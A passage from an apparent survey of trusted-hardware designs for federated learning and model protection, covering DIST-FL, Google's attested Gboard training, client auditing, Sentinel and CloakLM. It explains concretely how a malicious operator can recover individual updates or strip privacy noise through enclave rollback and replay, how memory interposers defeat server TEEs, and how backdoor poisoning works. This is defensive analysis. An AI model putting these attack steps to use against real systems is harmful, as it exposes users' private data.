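The operator can also learn individual updates from an honest enclave on intact hardware. It can roll the enclave back to an old copy of its state, and it can withhold messages from some clients. *DIST-FL* shows how to combine the two.

Suppose an enclave averages the updates of $k$ clients and publishes the result, $G_1$. The operator restores the enclave's state from before the averaging, holds back client $j$'s update and runs the step again, which gives $G_2$. The missing update is then

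$$W_j = k\,G_1 - (k-1)\,G_2 .$$

If three clients send 5, 2 and 8, the average is 5. If the operator rolls the program back and reruns it without the last client, the average is 3.5, and the operator can calculate that client's value as $3 \times 5 - 2 \times 3.5 = 8$. Each extra run exposes one client, so the operator can repeat this for all of them. If the program doesn't require a minimum number of clients, the operator can skip the rollback and let only one update through.

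Some aggregation rules make matters worse. Krum, which is meant to resist malicious clients, publishes the single update closest to the others. The operator can find out whose update it was by removing one client at a time, then exclude that client and repeat. With 50 clients, finding the first takes at most 49 trials, the second 48, and so on, for a total of at most 1,225. *DIST-FL* gives a factorial upper bound, which would make the attack infeasible, but that bound is far too high because the trials for successive clients add up instead of multiplying.

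An operator can also use rollback to bias the model. In one test, 30 of 100 clients had pictures of trucks. The operator excluded 25 of those 30, and the finished model recognised trucks poorly. An operator can gradually work out which clients have truck pictures by repeating a round without certain clients and watching the model's performance.

PPFL makes the subtraction harder by keeping the averages encrypted until a layer is finished. But its normal world counts the rounds, so a malicious operator could probably end a layer early, roll back, and end it again with one client left out. Kato and colleagues' OLIVE, which hides memory accesses, is vulnerable to both the replay and the biased selection because it assumes the server follows the protocol.

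*DIST-FL* replaces the single server with $2f+1$ servers, each with an enclave, of which up to $f$ may be malicious. Three features prevent the attacks:

- The enclaves choose the clients and record the choice in a shared ledger before anyone can see it. The ledger only allows additions, so a server that rolls back can't quietly choose again.
- The leading server's enclave adds up the updates and records the encrypted result in the ledger before releasing it. Recording every client's update instead would be far slower.
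- The leader can't start adding until $f+1$ servers have confirmed that it has all the updates they received. With five servers, two of which may be malicious, three confirmations include at least one from an honest server.

The prototype ran on 50 SGX machines in three data centres, with up to 3,400 clients. It matched the performance of a single enclave and had six times the throughput of its counterparts. A more serious drawback is that a majority of the servers must be honest, so clients get no protection if one company owns them all. The design also assumes that nobody can read an enclave's memory. Clients encrypt their updates with a new key each round, so a leaked key affects only that round, but one server with an interposer might still expose every update in it.

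### Who is supposed to guard the hardware?

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks are outside the threat model of their server TEEs. AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), where it said it planned no mitigations. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which responds to a reported attack by someone with access to the motherboard. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update, so current machines will stay vulnerable.

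De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the machine. DDRop needs one short visit to the machine, after which the attacker works entirely in software. A technician or contractor could make that visit, someone could install the board before the server is delivered, or a government could compel access. Chuang and colleagues add that many blockchain services accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is, so the attacker may be the machine's owner.

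The vendors' documents state the exclusion, but a customer who has heard only that the provider can't see the data would not expect it. For federated learning, the practical issue is who has physical access to the server. If a company rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud provider, the company controls the software and the provider controls access to the hardware. A physical attack then requires a dishonest employee or cooperation between the two companies. If the company keeps the server in its own building, the party that clients want protection from has physical access to the hardware, so attestation gives clients little assurance.

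Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest that clients check where a server is as well as what it runs. A service can prove that its machine is in a recognised data centre, or clients can accept only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. Clients using such a list would also reject reports signed with a key from a hobbyist's machine. Several blockchain services have begun to introduce both measures. Clients then have to trust the cloud provider and whoever keeps the list, although the hardware was meant to make such trust unnecessary.

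### Phones and other edge devices

De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of everyday phones and laptops needn't worry about DDRop, because it targets cloud servers that use DDR5 with TDX, SGX or SEV-SNP. That reassurance is about the owners' own data. It doesn't extend to DarkneTZ or PPFL, which protect a model from the phone's owner, who always has physical access to the device.

None of the six attacks was tried on TrustZone, so they are not evidence that a phone's enclave is either weak or strong. A phone's memory is usually soldered in place, often directly on top of the processor, and has no socket for an interposer. But TrustZone separates its two worlds with access rules and doesn't require encrypted memory. On a phone without such encryption, someone who tapped the memory could read the secure world's data directly, without a dictionary of ciphertexts. If every customer's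 phone carries the same model, one successful attack would be enough to steal it.

Edge learning also uses small servers in hospitals, shops and factories, and these servers are more like the machines in the experiments. If a developer sends a model to a hospital's own TDX server and relies on the enclave to hide it from the hospital, the hospital's technicians have all the access that DDRop requires.

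## When is it better to put the whole computation inside?

The main alternative to partitioning the model is to run the whole job in a confidential virtual machine, with a protected GPU if the model needs one. Nobody has to choose which layers to hide, and attackers have no exposed layers or masks to study. This is now usually the better choice on servers, but phones and small devices rarely have the hardware for it.

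### Why servers have less reason to partition

Yerbabuena's SGX enclaves were too small to hold a network like VGG-16, whose weights take up more than 500 MB. A confidential virtual machine can use most of a server's memory, so limited memory, the original reason for partitioning, no longer applies. Speed, the second reason, is also weaker now that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have their own TEEs. With tuned software, running in the TEE reduces a GPU's throughput by a few per cent, while a partition that keeps just a tenth of the work in an ordinary enclave can run several times slower than an unprotected GPU.

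Some of the remaining delay comes from the link between the processor and the GPU. In the first versions of TDX, a protected virtual machine treats every attached device as untrusted (Intel, 2024), so it must encrypt data and copy it through a staging buffer. A newer feature, TDX Connect, is meant to bring devices inside the protected boundary and make these transfers faster. Intel has built it into its Xeon 6 processors, but the devices and the host's software must also support it.

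Full enclosure works only if it covers every component that handles the secret. Jain, Go and Mahajan point out in *CloakLM* (2026) that a single machine or accelerator without a TEE removes the protection. Companies often serve large models on a mix of rented hardware, and Jain and colleagues say that most inference still runs without confidential computing. On an unprotected GPU, a partition or a masking scheme may be the only option. Even a confidential virtual machine has side channels. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data inside such a machine by watching shared parts of the processor, such as its caches. Intel leaves the defence to the software in the virtual machine.

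On phones, both of the old reasons still apply. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing avoid the problem by sending demanding work to servers, where language models run in TEEs or similar environments. The user's data has to leave the phone, and this approach needs a network connection, so it doesn't suit a camera or medical sensor that must work offline.

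### The end of SGX

On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that its upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to support SGX. Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The company had earlier said it had no plans to deprecate SGX on its Xeon Scalable processors.

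According to Antipov's *Конец эпохи SGX* (2026), the main problem with SGX was that each application had to be adapted to it. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets Intel's decision to end SGX as an implicit admission that AMD's approach of protecting whole virtual machines suited cloud hosts better.

The decision affects a large share of the designs in this field, including Yerbabuena, Origami, PPFL's server, OLIVE and DIST-FL, which all use SGX. Papaya, Meta's federated learning system, also adds up phones' updates in SGX enclaves. The operators of these systems have several years to move, and Intel has published a guide to migrating to TDX and confidential containers.

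Most of the algorithms should still work after a move from SGX to confidential virtual machines. OLIVE's sorting method, for example, would work in any TEE. Takagi and Hasegawa say that their method needs only attested execution, which SEV-SNP also provides. Attestation changes more, because an SGX measurement covers one small program, while an equivalent check of a confidential virtual machine has to cover its firmware, kernel, system image and application. Antipov warns that organisations that use SGX to verify particular components will have to rethink their architecture.

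If a TDX machine can hold the whole network, there is little reason to split the network as Yerbabuena does and run only the first four layers there, unless the remaining layers need a GPU that has no TEE.

### Training on encrypted uploads at Google

Federated learning originally left the data on each device, but Google has since redefined it. Under the new definition, clients keep control over their data and over the programs that may use them, but the data themselves can leave the device. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system built on this idea, which Google uses to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. The server enclaves run on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. A model's training goes as follows:

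1. The developer writes the training procedure as a Python program. An access policy contains the program's full text and hashes of the software that will run it. Google publishes the policy in a transparency log, a public record that outsiders can monitor.
2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key management service, which itself runs in a cluster of enclaves. The phone checks that the log includes both the key service's software and the access policy.
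3. The phone encrypts its training examples, ties the ciphertext to the policy, and uploads it. The phone's work is then finished.
4. Once enough uploads have arrived, the operator starts the program in a "root" enclave. The key service releases the decryption keys only if this enclave matches the policy.
5. The root enclave shares out the work among other enclaves, after checking each one's attestation and setting up an encrypted channel to it.
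6. The program trains the model, adds noise, and releases the noisy result to the operator.

The policy can also require a minimum version of AMD's firmware, so enclaves without the latest security fixes don't get the keys. Anyone can rebuild the enclave software from its public source code and compare the hashes. A developer may keep some parts private, such as settings or a method of preprocessing each user's data, and load them while the program runs. Auditors can't read those parts, but they can see how the public program uses them.

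The phones no longer receive a new model in every round, so they don't need enclaves as PPFL's phones do.

The key service also protects against rollback. Suppose a program trains for 1,000 rounds, releases a noisy model every ten rounds, and fails during round 206. A new enclave may resume from the encrypted state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. If it could resume from round 195, it would release the round 200 model again with fresh noise, and the operator could average the two versions to remove some of the noise.

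A log entry proves which program ran, but not that the program protects anyone, so the transparency log helps only if someone competent reads the programs. The developer has to make sure that every released result is anonymous. Daly and colleagues illustrate the interface with an example program that adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a running total. The system would log, attest and run this program like any other, yet a released total of 25 would reveal that the true total was between 15 and 35, which no useful differential privacy guarantee would allow.

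### How much noise, and what it bought

Google measures differential privacy for each device's data as a whole, using a number called zCDP, written $\rho$. A smaller $\rho$ means stronger privacy. In the simplest case, the program limits the size of each device's contribution to $C$ and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every round's sum. A device that takes part in $k$ rounds then costs

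$$\rho = \frac{k}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Google's method, MF-DP-FTRL, coordinates the noise between rounds so that some of it cancels out over time. This makes the formula more complicated. The method needs less noise for the same $\rho$ when each device appears in fewer rounds, spaced further apart.

The old system could only use phones that were charging, on Wi-Fi and available at the right moment, so it had little control over how often each one took part. The new system has all the uploads before training starts, so it can plan a rotation that uses every device once before repeating any. One English model trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 devices in each, so 11.8 million uploads had to fill 32.5 million places. No device needs to appear more than three times, and about 1,800 rounds can pass before one appears again.

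| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million over 38 days | 17.8 million over about 6 days |
| English model: most appearances by one device | 8 | 3 |
| English model: shortest gap between appearances | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |
| English model: noise multiplier $\sigma$ needed for $\rho = 0.232$ | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Live test of English models: $\rho$ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
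| Live test of English models: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The live test compared the new English model with the one already in use, on 3.5 million devices in each group. People in the two groups typed at about the same speed and corrected about the same number of suggestions.

A threefold reduction in $\rho$ sounds larger than it is on the more familiar scale, $\varepsilon$. Apart from a tiny failure probability $\delta$, one device's data can make any result at most $e^\varepsilon$ times more or less likely. The standard conversion is

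$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

When $\delta$ is one in ten billion, $\varepsilon$ falls from about 8.3 to about 4.7, and the factor $e^\varepsilon$ falls from roughly 4,000 to roughly 100. A worst-case factor of 100 is still a loose bound. In practice, attacks usually achieve much less than the bound permits.

So far, Google has used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters, which are far smaller than current language models. Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones would need GPUs in the worker enclaves. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses. If the enclaves hid this, the same noise would support a stronger privacy guarantee, because an observer couldn't tell whether a particular device had taken part in a round.

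Moving training to the server also exposes more data if the hardware's protection fails. The old system used cryptography to reveal only sums of many phones' gradients to the server. The new one uploads the training examples, so someone who could forge attestation or read an enclave's memory might recover what people had typed. The noise would not protect these examples, because the program adds it inside the enclave after decrypting them. Expiring keys limit how much old data an attacker could decrypt, although the key service enforces the expiry only on a best-effort basis. If the machines are in Google's own data centres, users also have to trust Google not to attack its hardware physically.

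### Clients as auditors

Takagi and Hasegawa address the same rollback problem with much less machinery on the server. They also coordinate noise between rounds, which makes rollback especially dangerous. Suppose one round's true sum is 5 and the enclave adds noise of 3, so it publishes 8. In the next round, it subtracts that 3 and adds fresh noise. A dishonest server fills this second round with fake clients that all send zero, then repeatedly rolls the enclave back and reruns the round. Over many runs the fresh noise averages out to zero, leaving −3. The server adds this to the published 8 and recovers the true sum of 5.

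An enclave that saves no state can't be rolled back, but a crash would erase its training record. Sealing the state protects against crashes but allows rollback. A third group of designs, including Google's key service, copies the state across several enclaves. Takagi and Hasegawa object that these designs need a lot of trusted code and fail if most of the enclaves crash or, in some versions, if an attacker can roll most of them back.

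Their own design uses a single server enclave that clients check. In each round, the server loads the saved state into the enclave, and a randomly chosen group of clients audits it. If the audit succeeds, the enclave produces proof that it used the latest state and followed the protocol, and the server stores the proof with the new state on an ordinary disk. The enclave completes the sum only after clients have verified the proof.

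The server can't choose its own fake clients as auditors because the selection is random. For example, if a tenth of all clients were fake and a false state could pass only when all eight auditors were fake, the chance would be $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million. Takagi and Hasegawa mention a failure rate of this order. The guarantee would be much weaker if a server could register unlimited fake clients. If half the clients were fake, a false state would pass about once in 256 attempts.

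Client auditing suits an organisation that has one enclave server and wants to keep the trusted code small, which makes formal proofs easier. Phones do less in Google's approach, since each one uploads its data once and doesn't have to stay available for auditing or training. But client auditing keeps the raw data on the phones, so a compromised enclave would expose updates instead of the original examples.

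### Poisoned data and attested training

As with PPFL, even a sound enclave will train on false data if clients send it. In Google's system, a modified phone can upload invented examples but not an arbitrary gradient, because the server computes the gradients. Differential privacy requires a limit on each contribution, which also limits the damage one phone can do. A large group of phones acting together could still do considerable damage.

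When training happens on the device, the server can ask for evidence that it was done properly. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation* presents a system for this called Sentinel. The training program runs in the normal world, while a small recorder in TrustZone logs the order in which the program's functions run and how the program uses important values, such as the training data, weights, gradients and loss. At the end of the round, the device signs the log together with the update and a fresh number from the server. The server discards the update if the log shows an unexpected jump or a weight that changed outside the normal training step.

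*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* reports tests with 100 clients on clothing pictures and CIFAR-10. The attackers tried to insert a backdoor that would make the model give their chosen label to pictures with a hidden trigger. Sentinel reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% in all eight tests. The best of the statistical defences, which look for unusual updates, left it between 0.1% and 49.5%. The statistical defences did worse when clients had different classes of pictures, because honest updates then look unusual too.

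On a Raspberry Pi, Sentinel increased training time by 9 to 20% and memory use by less than 1.5%. Only the recorder is in TrustZone, so Sentinel needs little secure memory and avoids the size limit that forces PPFL to train layer by layer.

The 0% result covers a narrow class of attacks, the kind Sentinel was built to detect. One attack redirected the program to a malicious training step, and the other replaced an honest update with a harmful one. If a phone's owner mislabels the pictures before the program loads them, the program runs normally and the log looks normal. Sentinel also does not cover physical attacks or manipulated sensors, which are left to other defences.

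Sentinel relies on a trusted server that sees every client's update, whereas PPFL and Google's system are meant to protect clients from the server. A designer who wanted both kinds of protection could check the logs inside a server enclave. In Intel's OpenFL, a server enclave already does something similar by checking what code ran in the clients' enclaves before it accepts their updates.

### What still gets out

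A fully enclosed model still has to answer queries, and its answers can reveal both the model and its training data. Zhang and colleagues built rough copies of fully shielded models from a small number of labels. Differential privacy limits what released weights and answers reveal about any one person's data, but it does little to stop someone from copying the model's abilities. To stop copying, a developer has to limit queries or return less information with each answer.

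A confidential GPU may also protect the weights less than customers expect. Jain and colleagues explain that the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. The GPU reads them for every request, and encrypting this memory would slow every read. The hardware controls which programs can access it, but someone who bypassed that control through the firmware, or probed the memory physically, could read the weights. Physical probing would probably be harder than the attacks on server memory, because a data-centre GPU's memory is in the same package as the processor, which leaves no socket for an interposer.

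Ordinary serving software would make the stolen bytes easy to interpret, because it stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in the same order every time. An attacker can use this regularity to work out where each layer begins and the shape of its matrices. CloakLM is designed to remove the regularity by shuffling the weights within and between layers and scattering them across the GPU's physical memory. It also shapes the traffic between processor and GPU so that an attacker can extract less. The serving program keeps a map of where the weights are and runs at nearly its normal speed.

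Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. CloakLM assumes that the host's operating system and GPU drivers are trustworthy, so it can't replace a confidential virtual machine when the cloud provider controls them. Shuffling the weights also leaves their values readable. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker could probably reorder the scattered pieces by comparing them with the public weights, much as ArrowMatch did with shuffled vectors.

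### Choosing a design for each goal

A hospital that wants to hide scans from a cloud provider should use a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU where one is available. Its software has to tie the attestation to the connection and require patched firmware, and the hospital has to trust whoever can physically reach the server. If the GPU has no TEE, single-use masks like Slalom's are the safest way to use it, as long as the weights don't need to be secret and the enclave has time to prepare the masks between requests. Yerbabuena's split needs less preparation, but is suitable only if the company trained the first layers from scratch and the attacker can't become a customer.

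For federated learning among millions of phones, running the server's whole computation in an enclave is the most practical choice if users accept encrypted uploads of their data. The program should be public, add enough noise before it releases anything, and run on a system that prevents rollback. People who don't want their raw data to leave the phone could prefer local training with client auditing. PPFL is still an option for small models when the phones' owners mustn't see each other's updates, as long as every phone that uses the finished model can keep the model's last layer in an enclave.

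A few hospitals with their own servers have an easier task. Each can train the whole network in a confidential virtual machine, as in Casella's tests, and another such machine can combine the updates. Each hospital guards the hardware that holds its own patients' data, but it also receives models trained on the other hospitals' data, so the shared models still need noise.

A developer who wants to hide weights from customers can best do so by keeping the model on a server. If the model has to run on the customer's device, the developer should first test whether all of it fits in the enclave and runs fast enough, as small models often do. For larger models, TEESlice is the strongest partition so far, but it needs a suitable public backbone and a regular supply of single-use masks. Neither approach works on today's phones for a large model trained from scratch. A TDX server in the customer's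 building has room for such a model, but the customer could attack the hardware.
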